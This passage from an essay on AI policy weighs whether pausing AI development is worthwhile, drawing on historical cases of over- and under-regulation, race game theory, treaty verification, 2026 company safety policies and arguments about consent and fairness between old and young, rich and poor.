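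Japan's government also ran campaigns to save electricity, which encouraged people to use less air conditioning. *Energy Saving May Kill* finds that people did, and that this raised deaths too, mainly on extremely hot days. If the government had closed the same reactors but helped elderly people pay for heating and cooling, it might have avoided many of the deaths.

### New medicines

Since 1938, American law has required drug companies to show that their products are safe. Amendments in 1962 also required them to prove that a drug works. In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman used earlier data to predict that, without the amendments, companies would have introduced about 40 new drugs a year. They introduced only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman calculated that the amendments harmed patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions, and found little sign that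 they had kept ineffective drugs off the market.

Comparing the United States before and after it required proof that drugs worked can't separate the law's effect from other changes in the 1960s. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas therefore compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet have such a requirement. In their 1978 study, the number of new drugs for a given amount of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The law probably explains part of the American decline, and the rest may have happened because companies were running out of easy discoveries.

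Later research supports Peltzman's general concern about delay. Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees that let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hire more staff and review drugs faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000.

The sedative thalidomide is the standard example of strict regulation preventing harm. It went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and then in dozens of other countries, where many women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. Very few of them were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety and never approved the drug.

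However, the rule that protected Americans came from the 1938 law, which Kelsey was applying, not from the 1962 amendments that the scandal helped to pass. Someone can therefore accept Peltzman's findings about proof of effectiveness and still think that companies should have to prove safety.

How strict a regulator should be also depends on the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how high a chance of approving a useless drug regulators should accept in a clinical trial. The usual limit is 2.5 percent. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best limit was 24 to 28 percent, but for prostate cancer it was 1.2 to 1.5 percent. An FDA that used one limit for everything would be too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others, and a single set of rules for all AI could have the same problem.

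### Golden rice

Golden rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. In 2014, Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay in approving golden rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over the previous decade. They calculated that, to delay approval, the government must have believed it carried costs of at least $199 million a year.

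The estimate that delays in approving golden rice led to the loss of 1.4 million life years assumes that the rice was ready and lacked only approval. The first version, from 2000, contained little beta-carotene. A much richer one followed in 2005, but breeders still had to cross it with the varieties that farmers grow, and they switched to another candidate after their leading one yielded poorly in field trials. Some of the loss was therefore due to ordinary technical problems, although strict rules on field trials probably made those slower to solve.

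Golden rice in the Philippines is a clearer case of precaution. The country approved it for commercial growing in 2021, after food regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States had found no safety problem, but a court there revoked the approval in 2024.

### Data protection and the early internet

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a closer parallel to AI because it mostly affects software. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and the number of new apps then fell by half. Most of the apps that left had few users. The bigger loss was in new apps. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so halving the number of new ones also removes some future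 hits. Janssen and colleagues estimated that the benefit people get from apps would fall by about a third in the long run.

Investment also suffered at first. An early version of a study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that the number of venture capital deals in Europe fell by about 18 percent relative to the United States. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that a week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer providers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They mostly dropped the smaller providers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent. By the end of 2018, however, websites were using as many providers as before.

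None of these estimates includes the value of privacy, which the law was meant to protect. If an app left because it could not legally collect its users' data, some users may be better off without it. Still, the studies support the optimists' concern that burdensome rules can favor large companies and prevent products that nobody will ever know about.

Thierer and other optimists contrast this with the early internet. A 1996 American law protected websites from most liability for what their users posted, and in 1997 the Clinton administration announced that the private sector should lead in developing online commerce. American companies went on to dominate the industry. Light regulation probably helped, since a site liable for every post could hardly have let millions of strangers write on it. But the United States also had more venture capital than Europe, a huge domestic market, and a network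 that grew out of decades of government funding. No one can test how much each of these factors mattered.

### Dangers that governments recognized too late

In the 1920s, doctors warned against putting lead in petrol after several workers who made the additive had died. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each. The total depends on how much low levels of lead affect intelligence, which is hard to measure, but even a quarter of that total would be an enormous loss.

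The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898. Britain banned the last common form of asbestos in 1999. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos exposure at work. In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban most uses of asbestos under the chemicals law that Sachs criticizes for putting the burden of proof on the government. A court threw out most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not justified it well enough.

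Governments acted sooner on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs, while scientists were still establishing what had caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty and its amendments will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born by 2100.

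Of all these cases, the phaseout of CFCs gives the most support to early action on a global danger. But it was an easy case, because industry soon found substitutes. A pause in AI development would mean giving up much more, including possible cures for diseases.

The European Environment Agency argues that the costs of preventing harm are immediate and easy to see, while the harm from inaction comes later and is easier to miss. Optimists argue that with a pause, the harm that is hard to see is the harm done by the pause itself. Each side is right about its own examples. Officials could estimate the cost of replacing asbestos, but they couldn't see who would get cancer 40 years later. In the case of thalidomide, the victims were visible, and the patients whom an undiscovered drug would have saved were not.

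### How many alarms were false?

Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which authors had accused regulators or the public of overreacting, and checked each against later scientific reviews. They found four false alarms, which they defined as cases where a government had acted and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
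| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is still unclear | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Governments never regulated it | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | The sweetener saccharin |

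Even these four cases are an odd basis for judging restrictions on technology, because only two involved restrictions on a product. One was a cancer warning on saccharin, which causes tumors in rats but apparently not in people. Another was the FDA's slowness to allow radiation that kills bacteria in food. In the third case, the US government set out in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread. About 40 million people got the vaccine before officials suspended the program because of a link to a rare nerve disease. In the fourth, the Department of Agriculture decided in 1971 to have more corn planted in case a crop disease returned in force.

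Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that the fear of them should not prevent justified precautions. Their count doesn't fully support this, because if all 32 unclear cases turned out to be false alarms, the total would be 36 out of 88, or 41 percent. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also argues that an earlier version of the review labeled some very uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values. Genetically modified organisms are among the unclear cases. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the genetically modified crops already on the market and found no good evidence that they were less safe to eat than conventional ones.

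Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm also leaves out the optimists' main complaint. Aaronson claims that fighting nuclear reactors did more harm than good, not that reactors pose no risk. A restriction that addresses a real danger can still kill more people than it saves, as Germany's reactor closures probably did, but it would not count as a false alarm under this definition.

Neither side's list can show how often governments make each mistake. Writers who oppose regulation tend to pick notorious cases, and no list can include the drugs that companies never developed because of regulation. The European Environment Agency chose its cases of late action after scientists knew the dangers were real, so its list omits warnings that governments were right to ignore. Even a reliable count would need to be weighted by harm, because leaded petrol alone did far more damage than all four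 false alarms combined.

### Can these cases guide a decision about AI?

In several of these cases, much of the harm came from the way governments applied caution. American nuclear regulators changed their requirements during construction, and Japan's government asked people to use less electricity without protecting those who most needed it. Precaution has sometimes gone better, as it did in 1974, when leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. They agreed on safety rules at a conference the next year, and officials relaxed the rules as the feared dangers failed to appear. In 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made with the technique. These cases suggest that governments should write better rules for AI rather than none. An optimist can fairly answer that the rules for AI will come from the same kinds of institutions that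 regulated nuclear power.

A more basic difficulty is that none of these technologies could have killed everyone. Germany's closures look like a mistake because a reactor accident would have to cost trillions of euros to justify them. Suppose an accident would instead have killed all eight billion people on Earth. At $10 million per life and a 0.1 percent chance of an accident each year, the expected loss would have been $80 trillion a year. Germany should then have closed every reactor at once, even with the same record of accidents and deaths from coal smoke.

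History also can't include a technology that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to record it. Anyone looking back would therefore see that humanity had survived every earlier technology, whether those technologies were safe or people were lucky.

The closest precedent may be nuclear weapons, which Aaronson mentions in the same post. Governments restrict them so tightly that nobody uses nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as moving rivers. Aaronson accepts this because the weapons kill millions, whereas ChatGPT, as far as he knew in February 2023, had killed nobody. Waiting for concrete harm before restricting a technology is reasonable only if the technology can cause what Wood calls harm but not ruin.

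Past cases of overregulation show that restrictions can kill people even when regulators sincerely care about safety, and that regulators may not notice the deaths. These cases are a good reason to expect a pause in AI development to do more harm than its supporters assume. They don't show that the risk from AI is low or that a catastrophe would be less bad.

The historical record matters more to people who think the risk of extinction is small. Suppose someone doubles their estimate of the expected harm from a one-year delay because of that record. If AI would avert a tenth of deaths, the delay would then have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.154 percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of 0.077. The typical skeptic puts the entire risk at only 0.12 percent, so they would reject the delay. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent would still find the delay worthwhile if it removed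 a hundredth of that risk.

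## Does restraint by one country or company make anyone safer?

Most precautions would work best if everyone adopted them, but a government or company can usually control only its own actions. Many optimists conclude that holding back is pointless. They tend not to separate three claims: that someone will build advanced AI whatever anyone else does, that a country or company that holds back only loses its lead to less careful rivals, and that restraint therefore has disadvantages and no safety benefit.

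The first two claims don't fully support the third. Something can be worth delaying even if it is certain to happen eventually, and a developer that falls behind has at least removed the danger posed by its own systems.

### Is advanced AI inevitable?

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published by Mechanize, the company Barnett co-founded, makes the fullest case for the first claim. It compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Its main evidence is that different people keep making the same inventions. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminum in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found that the Aztecs, after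 more than 10,000 years of separate history, also had irrigation, currency and tax officials.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have restricted some technologies, but they argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do nearly the same job. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, because nothing can substitute for them and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit them. They accept human cloning as an apparent counterexample, but say that it would take decades to give any country an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

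Simultaneous discovery shows that one inventor's decision to stay out rarely matters, but not that a joint decision would fail, because nobody was trying to prevent the telephone. The essay also concedes that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology they can't forgo, which is all a supporter of a temporary pause needs. Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, argues in a reply that people can also choose which kinds of technology to develop first. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, objects that the essay spends only a paragraph and a half on whether full automation would be good. That question matters because inevitability alone is no reason to hurry.

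*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics. The FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. Even without an explicit agreement, countries have mostly avoided editing the genes of human embryos, and China imprisoned someone who did it.

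Progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939. Grace thinks people wrongly dismiss any delay that isn't permanent. An eleven-year delay in AI would cut the risk by 43 percent if safety work removed 5 percent of the remaining risk each year.

Most of Grace's cases differ from AI in the way Barnett and colleagues describe, since a vaccine doesn't let one country dominate another. The strep A ban is also an awkward example for supporters of restraint, because a government held up a valuable technology for decades, which is what optimists fear. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel, and their record is mixed. Only nine countries have them some 80 years after the first test, but a single country could be enough to defeat a ban on dangerous AI.

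### Why would a country race?

American officials usually make the second claim about China. The US government's AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). In 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended a program, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to reach AGI first. Andreessen considers Chinese dominance of AI the technology's greatest risk. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the danger of AI more seriously but shares part of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

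Companies make the same argument about one another. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the case for racing into a payoff table. Each cell gives the first country's payoff and then its rival's.

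| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First country holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First country races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the first country does better by racing whatever the rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The same is true for the rival, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

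Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower two of the payoffs. They reduce the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because haste makes a catastrophe more likely for the winner too, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not be enough to dominate everyone else. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That is true only in a strict sense. With the new numbers, racing gains nothing if the rival holds back, but it still gains a point if the rival races. A country with any doubt about its rival would therefore race, unless its choice affected the rival's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would, because racing convinces the other side that it must race too. If the rival is certain to race when the first country does, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 3 × (1 − *b*), where *b* is the probability that the rival races even if the first country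 holds back. Holding back is better if *b* is below two thirds. Even with the original payoffs, it is better if *b* is below one third. These thresholds are only illustrations, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum meant the numbers to rank the outcomes.

They take no stand on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. The answer depends on whether having two reckless projects is worse than losing to the rival. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.12 percent, defeat by an authoritarian state is probably worse, so racing makes sense. Someone who puts it at 20 percent could reasonably prefer to let the rival race alone.

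### What does a second developer add?

The payoff table doesn't show where the danger comes from. Suppose a careful developer's AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's carries 15 percent.

| Situation | Risk if the careful developer continues | Risk if it stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each system adds its own danger | 23.5% | 15% |
| The careful system comes first and makes the rival's harmless | 10% | 15% |
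| The careful system makes the rival's harmless, but hurrying doubles its own risk | 20% | 15% |
| Each system adds its own danger, and the rival's risk is 25% without the careful developer's safety research | 23.5% | 25% |

When a careful developer stops and its rival continues, people are safer if each developer's system would add its own danger, or if the careful developer could win only by becoming careless. They are less safe if the careful developer's system would have protected them from the rival's system, or if the rival depends on the careful developer's safety research. So anyone who claims that restraint has no safety benefit is relying on a belief about what the leading developer would do with its lead.

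Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead would bring that kind of protection. AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only level 5 stops the most determined governments, so a rival could steal the leading model. The rival could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers.

A country's lead in AI determines how long it can pause before anyone overtakes it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. In late 2026, the best Chinese open models are still some months behind the best American models.

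A six-month pause can be worthwhile if the risk is high enough. If the risk starts at 10 percent and safety work removes 5 percent of it a year, the pause lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. Assuming AI would avert a tenth of deaths, that is more than six times the reduction needed to justify the delay. If the risk starts at 1 percent, the pause lowers it by only 0.025 points, which isn't enough. In both cases the leader uses up a lead it might need more later, when its systems are more dangerous.

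Catching up with today's best models is also easier than going beyond them, because a follower can copy. If the leader paused for a year, a rival that was six months behind and owed half of its progress to copying would catch up in six months. With nothing left to copy, it would then slow to half speed and end the year three months ahead instead of six. Fast copying therefore reduces both the benefit of gaining a lead and the harm of losing one.

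### One laboratory's restraint in a model

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three competing laboratories that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A laboratory that arrives sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them have. As in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the dangerous period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

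Gan adds up the danger over time as a cumulative hazard *H*, much as Trammell and Aschenbrenner do with their *X*. If one rule binds all three laboratories, another month of delay is worthwhile for them when it lowers *H* by more than the monthly discount rate *r*, which is 0.25 percent. A laboratory in a race accepts the month only if the reduction exceeds

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *κ* (kappa) is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each laboratory bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. With Gan's figures, the total is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

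The three laboratories therefore race. The best common rule for them would lengthen the period by 51 months, to 69, and cut the risk to 6 percent. Gan's calculation leaves out patients who would die during those extra months. But even if AI could prevent every death, that delay would need to lower the risk of extinction by only about 3.3 percentage points to save more lives than it lost.

If one laboratory alone slows almost to a stop, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls by 18 percentage points, to 57 percent. Gan stresses that this is only 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves, but it still contradicts the claim that restraint by one party achieves nothing. Most of the drop doesn't depend on the rivals' response, because the risk would have been about 61 percent if they had carried on at full speed.

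The drop depends on Gan's assumptions that the risks from each laboratory add together and that no laboratory's AI protects people from another's. The model also leaves out foreign rivals.

Partial restraint delays a laboratory less than one might expect. Its arrival time *T*, in months, follows from its research share *x*:

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1).

Cutting the share from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival only from 18 to 22.1 months, because computing power keeps growing and extra research brings diminishing returns. By Gan's formula for the prize, the laboratory's chance of winning would fall from 33 to about 27 percent if its rivals didn't change course. The 22.1 months is the slowed laboratory's own arrival time in an invented scenario, so it doesn't predict when the first such AI would arrive.

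At a starting risk of 25 percent, a common rule still cuts the risk to 3.8 percent, but the hurdle for a racing laboratory is only about seven times the shared hurdle. At starting risks below about 12 percent, the model can't reproduce the race it is meant to explain, so it is of little use to an optimist who puts the risk at 1 percent.

Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, raising safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 percent, because the laboratories respond by speeding up. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4 percent.

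### Agreements and verification

In the original payoff table, both countries prefer mutual restraint to a race, so anyone who uses the table to reject a unilateral pause has a reason to want an agreement to pause together. The remaining problem is that either country might cheat.

Suppose a country gets 3 points if it complies, 4 if it cheats and nobody notices, and 2 if inspectors catch it cheating and the other side starts racing. Cheating is worse than complying, on average, if the chance of getting caught is above one half. If a race is worth only 1 point to each side, that threshold falls to one third. Inspections can therefore be less reliable and still deter cheating when both sides believe a race is more dangerous.

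Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty along these lines. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. Members would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. People could keep using existing AI.

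Verifying limits on chips looks feasible, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips from a concentrated supply chain. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after four years a training run at the legal limit would achieve what now takes 81 times as much computing. The draft treaty therefore restricts some research on algorithms too, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the restriction. This is the treaty's weakest part, because a team of researchers is much easier to hide than a data center.

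Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and that the treaty would give up America's lead and might have to last for decades. They accept this because they consider even a 10 percent risk of extinction intolerable. If the halted AI would have averted a tenth of deaths, a thirty-year halt would need to lower the risk by 2.3 percentage points to be justified. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent could support that, but someone who puts it at 1 percent could not, however good the inspections were, because the entire risk is smaller than the reduction needed.

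### Promises and talks in 2026

In its first safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised unilateral restraint. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 version dropped that promise. Anthropic now says it will delay development while it is clearly in the lead, or if all its main competitors have strong protections that it hasn't matched.

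One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The change shows how competition can weaken a promise, although according to the policy itself, the situation Anthropic feared had not yet arisen. Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could achieve the highest level of security without government help.

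The same account gives some evidence that one party's restraint can influence others. Within months of the 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. But a company gives up much less by writing a policy than by stopping work, so this doesn't show that rivals would have joined a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word by withdrawing a promise, and that some no longer trust any laboratory's safety commitments.

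Seven months later, the industry's leaders were calling for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now learn so much from existing models. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but companies would coordinate to limit speed, first in democratic countries and then worldwide. Trent (2026) says in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within hours, but suspects that the proposal would protect the companies already in front. Even if so, the leaders' agreement undercuts the claim that every competitor is determined to race whatever the others do.

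Talks between governments have gone less far. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. In November, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details. A hotline requires little trust and could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI. Neither government has accepted the kind of inspections that Scher and colleagues describe. Until one does, an American pause longer than the US lead over China would depend on China choosing to slow down too.

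## Who may accept the risk for everyone else?

The calculations so far treat humanity as a single decision-maker with one set of gains and losses. In practice, a few companies and governments decide how fast AI develops, and everyone shares the danger. Nobody can opt out of the launch of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse a risky operation. So even if the benefits outweigh the risk on average, whoever makes the decision still needs the authority to risk other people's lives.

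### Häggström's argument from consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a drawbridge just as it starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane family would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to the head of an AI company who is about to release a new model. The model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could also kill billions of people, and nobody knows how likely that is. Unlike the driver, the head of the company doesn't first ask the people whose lives are at risk.

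Häggström asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent", which he thinks would require elections with AI risk at the center of the campaign and voters who understood it. He doesn't want to give each person a veto, as medical ethics does, because then no project that affects many people could go ahead. *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom and Amodei, sets the minimum for consent at a solid majority of the world's population. He also objects that Bostrom's paper on timing never mentions consent.

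Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weak here because a surgeon needs the patient's permission. Anyone who uses his numbers to justify a launch has to explain who agreed to it.

Consent matters more when the risk is larger. Häggström wouldn't object to a probability of 10^−30, because crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe. Governments accept the yearly risk of road deaths on their citizens' behalf without a referendum. But the typical skeptic's estimate of 0.12 percent is about ten times that yearly road risk, and most people would object if a stranger imposed it on their children. The consent argument is therefore strongest against optimists who think the risk is high but worth taking.

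Permission for one release wouldn't cover the next one either, because, as Häggström points out, the risks accumulate.

### People who never agreed to wait

Optimists can reply that a pause would also cause deaths among people who never agreed to it. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would result in 6.3 million more deaths.

Whether those deaths count as much as deaths caused by AI depends partly on the difference between harming people and failing to help them. A factory whose pollution gives people cancer harms them, but a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure only fails to help them. This distinction favors restraint by AI developers, because a company that pauses is like the scientist and one whose AI kills people is like the factory.

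The distinction between doing harm and allowing it is less helpful to a government that wants to impose a pause. Officials don't kill anyone themselves by allowing a launch, but they do actively block a cure if they forbid it. Someone who forces a surgeon at gunpoint to abandon an operation has harmed the patient, and an optimist can say the same of a government that stops medical progress by law.

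But the surgeon wasn't endangering anyone else. Suppose an ambulance could save a dying patient only by driving through a crowd. A police officer who stopped it would be letting the patient die, but the patient has no right to a rescue that puts the crowd in that much danger. Likewise, a pause wrongs the sick only if the risk AI imposes on everyone else is small enough to be justified, and the fact that a pause blocks cures doesn't show that the risk is that small.

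The distinction can also change the numbers. Suppose causing a death is *w* times as bad as failing to prevent one. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than

0.77*f*/*w*

percentage points, where *f* is again the share of deaths that AI would avert. If *f* is 0.1 and the two kinds of death count equally, removing a fiftieth of a 1 percent risk doesn't justify the delay. If causing a death is four times as bad, it just does.

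Neither a launch nor a pause could get everyone's agreement, so a majority vote may be the fairest way to choose. But the result could depend on the default. If a launch needs a majority and a pause doesn't, undecided people effectively vote for the pause.

### Rich and poor

A vote would also reveal conflicting interests that an average hides. Jones notes that people with low incomes should be more willing to gamble on AI, because extra consumption adds more to their well-being. The table uses Jones's formula to show the highest annual risk of extinction a person would accept in exchange for an AI that raises their consumption by 10 percent a year.

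| Gamma | Consumes $20,000 a year | Consumes $40,000 (US average in the model) | Consumes $80,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% |

With a gamma of 2, the poorest of these three people would accept about five times as much risk as the richest. This assumes that everyone's consumption grows equally fast. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI and the poorest person's consumption grew by only 2 percent a year, that person would accept a risk of 0.8 percent, the same as the richest.

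Poor people's willingness to gamble is also an awkward reason for risking everyone's life. They would accept the risk because they have so little, and richer people could give them money without endangering anyone.

### Old and young

Suppose launching today carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, and launching next year carries 18 percent. Someone who is sure to survive the year should wait, because waiting raises their chance of living to enjoy the benefits from 80 to 82 percent. An 80-year-old American has roughly a 5 percent chance of dying within the year, so waiting lowers their chance to about 78 percent. Waiting makes no difference to someone with a 2.4 percent chance of dying within the year, which Americans reach around their early seventies.

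Most people are younger than that. If everyone voted in their own narrow interest, the majority would choose to wait and would outvote the people with the least time left.

Bostrom argues for giving extra weight to people who are worse off, drawing on prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to such people. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them can't wait for better odds. Bostrom notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left, on average, than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. He concludes that giving priority to the worse off favors an earlier launch than his main results do.

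This conclusion depends on who counts as worse off. Bostrom thinks it makes more sense to compare people's whole lifespans than the years they have lived so far, which would make the young worse off. He gives the example of two people, aged 10 and 20, who will each die at 30 without a drug that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim, and comparing whole lifespans makes their claims equal. By that measure, the young in rich countries are mostly better off than the old, because they will benefit from decades of medical progress.

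### The "full cup" view

Another way of comparing lifespans is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but living much longer adds little. The best launch date would then be significantly later, because the centuries that AI might add to people's lives would lose most of their value, although a better quality of life would still count. The young would now have the strongest claim, since a failed launch could take the rest of their 70 years, while the old would have little to lose either way.

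Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of abilities. If AI restored people's health and their friends and family lived on too, he sees no reason why a year of life should stop being valuable at 70. Even now, many old people badly want to live. He cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

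That is a good reason to reject the full cup view, but it doesn't show that old people have as strong a claim to extra centuries as children have to grow up. The patients were trading their own time for their own health, not for someone else's life. A person can value an 80-year-old's future and still think dying at 10 is worse than dying at 80, and a failed launch would kill about two billion children.

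### Private gains, shared losses

AI developers can gain far more from a launch than other people do, while everyone shares the loss if it causes a catastrophe. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion but carry a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is $80 billion, but the company's 5,000 employees bear only $50,000 of it. The company comes out ahead even after counting its employees' share, but society is better off only if everyone else gains more than $70 billion.

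Developers' willingness to risk a catastrophe is weak evidence that going ahead is best for everyone, though they could be right that it is. They would die in one too, and by Jones's reasoning the rich ones have little to gain from more money. But Bostrom notes that some people may want to speed up AI for glory or influence as well as profit. Amodei has put the risk at 10 to 25 percent, so Häggström rules out ignorance of the danger. He suggests instead that developers think someone else will build the technology anyway, trust themselves more than their rivals, are confident of solving the safety problems in time, and face market pressure.

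A government could in principle consent on its citizens' behalf. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted AI companies' calls for a slowdown because of competition with China. Trump has a democratic mandate, but votes reveal little about what people want done about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39 percent of American adults trust neither party to handle AI well. Businesses don't have much of a mandate either, since only 27 percent of Americans told Gallup (2026) that they trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly.

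### What would the public accept?

Häggström expects that if someone asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a 1,000-year life, most would find the question absurd and wouldn't agree to even 1 percent. The polls below don't test this, because none included a question about the maximum risk people would accept.

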